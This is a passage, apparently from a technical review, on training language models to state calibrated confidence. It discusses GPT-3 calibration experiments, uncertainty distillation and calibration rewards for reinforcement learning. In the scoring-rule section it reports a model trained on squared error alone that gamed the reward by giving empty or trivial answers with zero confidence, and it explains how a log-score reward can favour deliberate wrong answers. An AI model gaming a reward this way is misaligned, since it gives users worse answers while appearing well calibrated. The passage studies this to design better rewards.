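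The conflict showed up during training. As the model fitted the labels more closely, its squared error against the actual outcomes levelled off or rose, even on the training questions. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples. Where the error rose, the model's earlier confidences may have partly separated individual right and wrong answers, and further training may have reduced that separation.

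The indirect logit had a better target, because each label marked whether one particular answer was correct. Its cross-entropy loss, like that of the P(IK) head, is a proper scoring rule. Hilton said in TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022) that developers don't normally use such a rule to train models to put uncertainty into words, and that models learn to "rehash canned responses". As a next step, he and his co-authors proposed reinforcement learning, which can use such a rule to reward stated confidence.

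The labels also bear on the worry that a model might be calibrated only because it imitates a calibrated speaker. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 could not have copied its confidence from people, because people are good at different things. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at products like 2 × 3 × 7. They also think a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. But fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to imitate the labels, which are what a calibrated speaker would report if they knew its average accuracy on each kind of arithmetic question and nothing about the particular answer.

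### Five first names

In a second version of the experiment, GPT-3 stated its confidence using one of five words. Each word stood for a 20-percentage-point range, which Lin and colleagues scored at its midpoint (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). They tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better, so they used the names throughout.

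The difference is too small to matter much, but it shows that the model didn't need the ordinary meanings of the confidence words. It learned to sort its answers into five classes with arbitrary labels. The results also suggested that GPT-3 would state a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in training, so it may also have treated percentages as separate labels rather than points on a scale.

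### Results on the new questions

The table shows how each method did after training on addition and subtraction. Squared error is the Brier score multiplied by 100. Calibration error is similar to ECE, except that every bin holds the same number of answers. Lower is better for both. The constant guess is the single number that scored best on the training set.

| Method | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
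|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated confidence, names | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Lin and colleagues use the numbers for their main comparison and the names when they test explanations, so the paper has two sets of scores for stated confidence. They say the two versions perform similarly, but the scores differ by 7 points on multi-answer questions, which is more than some of the differences the explanations depend on.

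On multi-answer questions, numerical confidence clearly beat everything else. On multiplication and division, it did worse than the answer logit, which involved no training, and about as well as the constant guess. Lin and colleagues point out that the constant guess should do well there because those questions are only a little harder than the training set.

The constant guess can also be used to work out how much of the success came from getting the average confidence right. If a constant c is used on a set with accuracy a, its expected squared error is a(1 − a) + (a − c)² and its calibration error is |a − c|. The published figures imply that GPT-3 was right on about 26% of add-subtract questions, 57% of multi-answer questions and 18% of multiply-divide questions. A constant set to GPT-3's actual accuracy on each test group would have had a squared error (×100) of about 24.4 on multi-answer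 questions and 14.6 on multiply-divide questions.

Numerical confidence did slightly better than this stricter standard on multi-answer questions (22.0) and slightly worse on multiplication and division (15.5). The names showed the reverse pattern, at 29.0 and 12.7. Matching those averages is an achievement, because no forecaster would know them in advance. Numerical confidence beat the best constant on multi-answer questions despite being poorly calibrated, so it must have carried some information about which ones GPT-3 got right. But most of its lead over the other methods came from recognising that the new questions were easier, which is clear from reading a question such as "Name any number smaller than 621".

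Numerical confidence's lead also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, it scored 36.3 on multi-answer questions, barely better than the answer logit's 37.4. GPT-3 did so badly on those training tasks that confidence labels above 50% were rare, although most multi-answer tasks required them. On addition and subtraction, numerical confidence scored 17.0, better than the constant guess at 20.1 but worse than the answer logit at 15.5. With either training set, the untrained answer logit did better than stated confidence on questions with a single right answer, where the probability isn't split among several correct answers.

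### Whether GPT-3 copied its token probabilities

One explanation for the results is that GPT-3 learned to write out its answer logit as a percentage. Lin and colleagues reject this because stated confidence did better than the answer logit on multi-answer questions, and because the two methods' errors in multiplication and division were only moderately correlated across sub-tasks.

Neither reason is conclusive. The constant guess, which contains no information about any answer, also beat the answer logit on multi-answer questions. The correlation compares the two methods' errors on each sub-task, and these can differ just because the methods report confidence on different scales. Comparing the two methods' confidences for each answer would be more direct.

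Stated confidence did worse than the answer logits on multiplication and division, but this result is better evidence for the authors' view. If GPT-3 had copied its answer logits, it should have scored close to 10.4, where lower is better. It scored 15.5, so it was probably not reporting its token probabilities, which contained useful information about those answers that the stated numbers left out. Training on category labels would be expected to have this effect, because such labels reward the model for ignoring differences between answers of the same kind.

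Newer models can behave differently. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models learned to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. Their confidence tracked true accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, it tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option, whether or not that option was correct. The models learned to track concentration early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and this never extended far beyond the training questions. So on unfamiliar questions, a model's stated confidence can reflect its answer distribution even though it was trained to predict correctness. GPT-3 could not have relied on that signal for the multi-answer group, where a wide spread of answers doesn't indicate doubt.

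### Simple rules about difficulty

GPT-3 might instead have learned a few rules, such as stating lower confidence when the numbers are longer. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same labels, giving it only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error was 29.7 on multi-answer questions, compared with 29.0 for GPT-3 using names, and 17.7 on multiplication and division, compared with 12.7.

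The first of these comparisons is nearly a tie, although numerical confidence would have come out well ahead. The second gap is larger, but the regression was a weak baseline that did worse than the constant guess. It was fitted without any multiplication problems, so it had no basis for estimating how much harder multiplication is than addition. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and could have learned this from it, without any knowledge of its own abilities. In their slides, Lin and colleagues ask whether simple heuristics explain the results and answer "Not for heuristics we tested", which is about as much as the experiment supports.

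Later work has strengthened the case against the crudest rules. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes on a model's activations predicted its success rate on competition mathematics better than the length of the problems or the words in them did. But a network can judge difficulty from the meaning of a question without any knowledge of its own state.

### Features present before fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues favour a third explanation, that GPT-3 already represented something relevant to its uncertainty and fine-tuning taught it to express this. They call the evidence tentative, and they answer this question with "Maybe" in their slides.

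Part of the evidence comes from text embeddings of each question together with GPT-3's answer. The team obtained these from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to compare meanings. A trained projection of the embeddings onto two dimensions separated right from wrong answers in multiplication and division reasonably well. A linear probe trained on the embeddings to predict correctness scored 14.0 on multiplication and division and 31.2 on multi-answer questions.

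The probe transferred, but it only narrowly beat the constant guess on both groups. On multiplication and division, its score was only 0.6 points better than a constant set to the true average. An embedding of an arithmetic question also reflects the operation and the size of the numbers, which predict difficulty for almost any model of that period. Good predictions don't require access to the model's own state, as with the small text embedder that Seo and colleagues used. The GPT-3 embeddings show that useful information was available before the confidence training, but not that this information was about GPT-3.

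Lin and colleagues also tested prompting without fine-tuning. They put up to 50 random add-subtract examples in the prompt, each with GPT-3's answer and the category label. They drew new examples for each test question because, with a fixed set, the model tended to copy the most recent one. They also averaged the model's five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability, rather than taking the top one. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated with few examples, improved from about 25 onward, and at 50 came close to the fine-tuned model, which had trained on more than 2,500.

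Fifty examples cover only a small fraction of the tasks and levels in CalibratedMath. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned new features that also work on the test groups from so few examples, so it must have used features it already had. This is their strongest argument, and it makes it likely that fine-tuning mostly brought out an existing ability. That might have been an ability to assess its own uncertainty, but a general estimate of which sums are hard, adjusted to the low confidences in the examples, would produce the same improvement.

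Later evidence suggests that models hold information about their errors that they don't express. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes on activations predicted models' success better than the confidence the models stated without special training. In arithmetic, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that could recover the first digit of the correct sum even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. The probes were accurate only in the deeper layers, which suggests that they weren't doing the addition themselves, since they should then have worked wherever the activations contained the two numbers to be added. However, the paper doesn't claim that the probes read a clean representation of the right answer.

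If GPT-3 had a trace of this kind, comparing it with the written answer would have helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. Training on the category labels did not encourage this comparison, because right and wrong answers in the same sub-task had the same label.

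## Turning sampled answer frequencies into stated confidence

Lin and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-3, or show it dozens of examples, before its stated confidence was informative. Later chat models give a number when asked. Those numbers were useful but uneven, so researchers went back to training models, with finer labels. They sampled many answers to each question and based the label on how often the model gave each answer.

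### How far asking gets

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asked five chat models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Developers had trained these models on human ratings of their replies, which can push most of the probability onto one preferred answer. In tests on Llama 2, this training generally made the model's own probabilities less well calibrated.

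The team compared each stated confidence with the model's answer probability. Many chat models did not offer token probabilities, so the team estimated the answer probability from ten sampled answers, as the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of both the stated confidence and the estimated probability on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

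| Model | TriviaQA: answer probability / stated | SciQ: answer probability / stated | TruthfulQA: answer probability / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

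Stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, without any fine-tuning for it. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped further on the two harder sets, and cut GPT-4's calibration error on SciQ to 0.056. On TriviaQA, though, stated confidence mostly improved in scale rather than in how well it ranked the answers. The ranking measure barely changed for ChatGPT (0.869 to 0.879) and fell for Llama 2 (0.865 to 0.793).

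Calibration was worse on harder tasks. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, while their accuracy on school word problems was much lower. Better prompts reduced the calibration error considerably but did less to make stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

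The strongest models have since improved. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and somewhat underconfident on the easiest.

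### From a hundred samples to a label

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3B and Ministral-8B, to state in a single reply a confidence that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. For training, they used 20,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and another 20,000 from SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations.

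The model answers each question 100 times, and a program merges answers that mean the same thing. For multiple-choice questions, the program only has to extract the chosen option and ignore punctuation and capitalization. Open-ended questions would need something like the grouping by meaning that Farquhar and colleagues used.

An answer's share of the samples is often too high to serve as its probability of being correct, so Hager and colleagues correct the shares with isotonic regression. This method looks for a curve c that turns a share f into a probability. It picks the curve that comes closest to the actual outcomes y (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), on the condition that the curve never falls as the share rises:

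minimise Σᵢ (c(fᵢ) − yᵢ)², with c(f) ≤ c(f′) whenever f < f′

Where accuracy falls as the share rises, the method merges the neighbouring groups and gives them all their combined accuracy. In the invented example below, the four groups are the same size and the middle two are out of order.

| Times given in 100 samples | Share of such answers that were right | Corrected probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
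| 20 | 10% | 10% | very low confidence |
| 40 | 32% | 30% | low confidence |
| 60 | 28% | 30% | low confidence |
| 80 | 55% | 55% | medium confidence |

The labels come from five bins of equal width, so "medium" covers 40% to 60%. Finally, Hager and colleagues fine-tune the model on its own replies, each containing sampled reasoning, the answer and the label. They include the correct answer whenever the model has produced it, and at most one wrong answer per question.

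### What the label now reports

In the last row, the model gave an answer 80 times in 100, so its probability of giving that answer is about 0.80. The label is "medium confidence" because 55% of answers with that frequency were right. On an easier set of questions, 90% of such answers might be right, and the same frequency would be labeled "very high confidence". A model that learned these labels perfectly would state how likely its answer was to be correct, but a user could not tell from the label how often the model would repeat the answer.

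The answer key affects the label only through the curve, so a wrong answer that the model gives 80 times gets "medium confidence", just as a right one would. Two answers to the same question can still get different labels, which P(IK) and the category labels used for GPT-3 do not allow.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, leave out the correction. They add hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" to a model's sampled answers according to how consistent the samples are, then fine-tune on the hedged answers. This needs no answer key. The hedge describes the answer probability itself, so in the example above it would correspond to 80% rather than 55%.

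### Results on MMLU and SocialIQA

Hager and colleagues compared their method with five others. The token-probability baseline averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and applies its own isotonic correction. P(IK) here is a classifier on the model's activations, and semantic clustering measures how much 20 samples vary in meaning. The table shows AUROC.

| Method | MMLU, Llama-3B | MMLU, Ministral-8B | SocialIQA, Llama-3B | SocialIQA, Ministral-8B |
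|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distillation | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.784 | 0.632 |
| Token probability | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.600 |
| Prompting | 0.548 | 0.587 | 0.545 | 0.539 |
| P(IK) | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.587 |
| P(True) | 0.550 | 0.471 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Semantic clustering | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.601 | 0.603 |

Uncertainty distillation ranked answers best in all four settings, and it needs only one reply per question. Its AUROC leads are large for Llama-3B but only about 0.03 over semantic clustering for Ministral-8B. These smaller leads are weaker evidence, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01 with 2,000 MMLU test questions.

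Without training, a small model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. When Llama-3B was prompted for its confidence on SocialIQA, 68% of its lowest-confidence answers were right, compared with 65% of its highest-confidence answers. After training on MMLU, 76% of the answers it labelled "high" or "very high" were right, compared with 65% with prompting.

Hager and colleagues plotted accuracy for each confidence label, and accuracy rose with stated confidence roughly as intended. They did not report ECE, because a phrase such as "medium confidence" has no exact number to compare with accuracy.

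For Llama-3B on SocialIQA, the isotonic step raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.784. The isotonic curve never falls, so it cannot reverse the order of two answers, and the improvement probably comes from how the corrected frequencies are divided into five bins. An overconfident model gives many of its answers in more than 80% of samples. Without correction, all of these would be labeled "very high confidence", and the model would have few distinctions to learn.

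Hager and colleagues say the trained model states uncertainty "based on its own internal state". The labels come from the model's own samples, but none of these baselines tests whether the model instead predicts the labels from the question's topic and wording.

### Lost accuracy and wrong answers

Training also made the answers less accurate. Compared with the untrained model under the same prompt, accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.3% to 53.2% for Llama-3B and from 63.7% to 60.1% for Ministral-8B. On SocialIQA, it fell by 3.2 and 0.9 points. Hager and colleagues call the decrease small, but Llama-3B's eight-point loss on MMLU is large for a model that users mainly want answers from, even if its stated confidence improves.

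Wrong answers in the training data may be one reason that accuracy falls. A model needs them to learn when to state low confidence, but it may also learn to answer wrongly by imitating them. Hager and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers with Instruct-T5, a smaller model that they had trained themselves. With no wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.723 and its accuracy was 52.9%. With up to three per question, AUROC rose to 0.757 and accuracy fell to 44.7%.

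Leaving out hard questions can make the confidence labels too uniform to learn from. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on labels based on the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly every label was 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

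Cacioli then put the other questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model stated 5% or 95% almost every time, because its sampled answers to 85% of the training questions were either all right or all wrong. Answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers given 5% were right 22% of the time. This follow-up was outside the original plan and used one small model. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points in both versions, although the first contained only correct answers, so imitating wrong answers can't be the whole cause.

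Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a way to keep most of the accuracy. They train the model on the confidence tokens of every reply, but on the reasoning and answer tokens only when the answer is correct. Their label is halfway between the question's success rate q, measured from 50 samples, and the outcome z for the particular answer:

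label = 0.5q + 0.5z

If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, a right answer gets a confidence label of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The average label is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, the same as the success rate, but the labels also train the model to distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones. With the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model Qwen3, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.80 and ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14, while accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.5%.

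### Questions the model has seen before

Isotonic regression assumes that answer frequency relates to accuracy in the same way on the calibration questions as on new ones. If the model has memorised the calibration answers, its frequent answers to those questions will be right unusually often, and the fitted curve may overstate confidence on other questions. Outsiders cannot check for this in most current models because developers keep the training data secret.

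Hager and colleagues compared FLAN-T5, whose earlier training had included questions from the calibration set, with Instruct-T5, which had not been trained on any of the 15 tasks involved.

| Model | Uncertainty distillation | Without isotonic correction | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-T5 (questions new) | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.667 |
| FLAN-T5 (questions seen) | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.892 |

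The method still produced informative confidence for FLAN-T5, but it no longer beat token probabilities. Hager and colleagues think those probabilities were already well calibrated on such familiar material. The correction slightly lowered FLAN-T5's AUROC. It made no difference to Instruct-T5, whose answer frequencies already matched its accuracy.

### Corrected frequencies in larger models

Hager and colleagues left transfer to unseen tasks for future work. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested such transfer in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They drew ten samples per question, took the most common answer and gave it a confidence label based on how often answers with the same share of samples were correct in that dataset. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version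 of MMLU in which most questions have ten options, an answer that appeared in eight of the ten samples might get a label of only 0.35. They added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to the labels so that the model would not memorise a few fixed values.

The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini on new questions from the datasets it was trained on. The "sampled share" columns show the scores from using the raw share of the ten samples as the model's confidence.

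| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of sampled share | ECE before | ECE after | ECE of sampled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

After training, the model's stated confidence ranked answers about as well as answer frequencies from ten samples did, and better on TriviaQA. Accuracy hardly changed. The TriviaQA result might mean the model had learned something beyond its answer frequencies, such as which topics it tends to get wrong. It could also be a statistical effect, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of the true frequency and a trained model can average out the noise.

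Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version on the raw shares, without the correction. AUROC stayed about the same, but ECE on GSM8K was 0.37 instead of 0.04. A high ECE was expected, because even a perfect report of the sampled shares would have had an ECE of 0.33. With numerical labels, the correction changes the scale but not the ranking, which supports the idea that it helped Llama-3B by spreading answers across the bins.

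### New subjects

To test transfer, Steyvers and colleagues trained on all three datasets and tested on TruthfulQA, medical questions (MetaMedQA) and legal questions (LegalBench). GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose on TruthfulQA (0.67 to 0.73), medicine (0.71 to 0.75) and law (0.58 to 0.63). Its ECE improved on medicine (0.23 to 0.18) and law (0.33 to 0.20) but worsened on TruthfulQA (0.10 to 0.18). Llama also improved on medicine and law, but on TruthfulQA its AUROC barely changed and its ECE worsened from 0.08 to 0.18.

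The result on TruthfulQA probably reflects the training mix. The researchers removed many questions on which the samples all agreed, which left mostly hard ones, and the published figures imply that the average label was about 0.32. GPT-4.1-mini got 78% of the TruthfulQA questions right. Always stating 0.32 would have given an ECE of about 0.46 on TruthfulQA, 0.36 on medicine and 0.30 on law, so the model did raise its confidence on the easier material. Some of that adjustment requires no information about the model's own accuracy, since each TruthfulQA question has only two options.

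Training on a single dataset transferred less well. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on MMLU-Pro reached 0.62 after training on GSM8K but only 0.55 after training on trivia. Training on GSM8K lowered its AUROC on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71.

When Wang and colleagues moved from mathematics to general question answering, calibration and discrimination diverged more sharply. ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less overconfident but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score on the new tasks was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. The team had designed this training as preparation for reward-based training, which raised AUROC again.

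### Comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training a model to state its confidence in single answers also helps it say which of two questions it is more likely to get right, as it should if the model has learned to assess its confidence. On the three new subjects, this training did not help GPT-4.1-mini pick the question with the higher sampled share, and its score fell by about 0.02 on average. Training on comparisons did not improve its stated confidence in single answers either. Results for Llama were similar.

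They conclude that the model learns the two skills as separate routines and does not read both from one underlying signal. That would count against the simplest version of the readout view, in which training connects a stored confidence value to the words that express it. But the model states its confidence in a single question after writing its answer, whereas in the comparison task it chooses between the questions before answering either. A signal that depends on the written answer would be missing during the comparison, even if the model used it reliably elsewhere.

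Training on both tasks together gave the best stated confidence on new subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose to 0.76 on TruthfulQA, 0.79 on medicine and 0.66 on law, although joint training also used more examples. Its average comparison score on the new subjects rose from 0.67 with training on comparisons alone to 0.73 with joint training, while Llama's fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

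## Training stated confidence with scoring rules

To train a model on confidence labels, researchers must first decide what number it should state for each answer, usually by drawing many samples. With a proper scoring rule, the model states a confidence, a program checks the answer, and the rule computes a score from the two. Researchers don't need to estimate the true chance that the answer is right, because the model gets its best average score by stating that chance.

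### Why the true probability is the best report

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. Under squared error, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. On average, the model pays:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Other plausible penalties, such as absolute error, lack this property. The average absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If p is 0.7, this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained with absolute error would therefore state 100% for every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

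The probability p depends on the information available to the model about the question. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. If it cannot distinguish the two halves, its best report is 0.7 for every question, with an average penalty of 0.21. If it can, it states 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, which lowers the average penalty to 0.17. Unlike the category labels used for GPT-3, scoring rules therefore reward any extra information about which answers are right, and they reward it equally whether it comes from the question's topic or the model's own state.

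### A reward for being right as well

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at a question and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

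R = z − (q − z)²

Its average value is p minus the average penalty above, which simplifies to:

p² − (q − p)²

A model with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 0.7, and 0.49 − 0.29², or about 0.41, if it states 0.99. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

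Without the reward for correctness, the model could score higher by giving worse answers. If it honestly reported its probability p of being correct, it would earn −p(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 0 or 1, and a model can easily bring p to 0 by giving a wrong answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on squared error alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

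The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but it can cause the same problem even with a reward for correctness. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 10%. Under RLCR, the reward is 0.19 if the answer is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. With the log score in place of squared error, the reward is 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 if the answer is right and ln 0.9 = −0.11 if it is wrong. Because the right answer now gets the lower reward, the model would gain by making its answer worse.

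The table gives the average reward for an honest report under each rule.

| Chance of being right | Correctness and squared error | Squared error alone | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

In the last column, an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would shrink this range but never eliminate it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Squared error never exceeds 1, so with that penalty a reward of 1 for correctness is enough to eliminate it.

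Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could give the invalid answer −1. When trained with squared error, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. When trained with the log score, it almost always answered −1 with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. On real questions, the log score led to only slightly lower accuracy (59.5% against 62.1%) and slightly worse calibration. A reward can therefore favour deliberate errors even when training doesn't lead the model to make them.

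### HotpotQA and six unseen datasets

The main RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets of trivia, science, common sense and mathematics that it had not trained on.

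The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and two other ways of getting a confidence for the ordinary model's answers. One is to train a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question and the written solution, whether the answer is right. The other is to average the answer's token probabilities.

| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Unseen datasets: AUROC | Unseen datasets: ECE |
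|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cost almost no accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%), and its accuracy on the unseen datasets was slightly higher (56.2% against 53.9%).

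The ordinary model was a weak baseline. It got 37% of HotpotQA answers and 46% of the others wrong, and its ECE was 0.37 and 0.46, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Much of RLCR's improvement in ECE came from no longer doing this. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for always stating 62%.

RLCR can also be compared with a constant guess on the six unseen datasets. Always stating 44%, its accuracy on held-out questions of the kind it had trained on, would have given an average ECE of about 0.24 and an average Brier score of about 0.26. RLCR scored 0.21 on both. Its calibration was therefore only a little better than the constant guess's, but its confidence also carried information about which answers were right.

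RLCR answered 12% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of CommonsenseQA's questions, with an ECE of 0.30. Those figures imply an average stated confidence of about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. The model's confidence was therefore only about 15 percentage points higher on the easier set, although its accuracy was 79 points higher.

### Reasoning that commits the model to an answer

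The answer-token probabilities in the table come from the model with ordinary training and have an ECE of 0.36. Since 63% of its answers were right, this implies an average token probability of about 0.99. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning. Once it has written that the chemist must have died in Paris, it is almost certain to give "Paris" as its answer.

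The token probability of a final answer is conditional on the reasoning before it, so it can be far from the answer probability. If six in ten chains of reasoning end at Paris and four at Lyon, the answer probability of Paris is about 0.6, yet each chain may give its own final answer a token probability of 0.99. To estimate how probable each answer is, a researcher has to sample the reasoning as well as the answer.

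Even so, these inflated probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers about as well as RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69 and a margin of error of about 0.04 on each. Small differences between probabilities just below 1 still helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and a correction such as isotonic regression might have fixed much of the calibration error. Damani and colleagues did not include a corrected version, so the gap in ECE exaggerates how much more useful the stated confidence was on HotpotQA.

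On the unseen datasets, the comparison depends on the task.

| Dataset | RLCR stated confidence (AUROC) | Answer-token probability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MATH-500 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The token probabilities did better on both mathematics sets but were no better than chance on the two sets that test factual recall. Their advantage in mathematics disappeared when the ordinary model trained on mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA. Its answer-token probabilities then had an AUROC of 0.54 on MATH-500 and 0.48 on GSM8K.

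RLCR's reward depends only on the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right, not on its token probabilities. A model that stated its answer-token probability of 0.99 as its confidence would therefore lose reward if fewer than 99% of such answers were right. The trained model may still use token probabilities when it states its confidence. The two columns also come from different models, and Damani and colleagues did not compare RLCR's stated confidence with the token probabilities of RLCR's own answers.

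### What the written analysis adds

An RLCR model can base its confidence on everything it has just written, and a separate classifier can read the same text. The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, though not on unseen tasks. When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), with the same ECE of 0.10. This isn't a clean comparison of self-assessment with outside assessment, because the classifier rated answers from a model other than the RLCR model. But it shows that a classifier can predict correctness well from the text of a solution, without access to the activations of the model that wrote it.

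Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward, but writing an analysis before stating the confidence also helped somewhat. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the unseen datasets, while its replies on HotpotQA became less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model for an analysis barely helped, leaving its ECE at 0.34 on HotpotQA.

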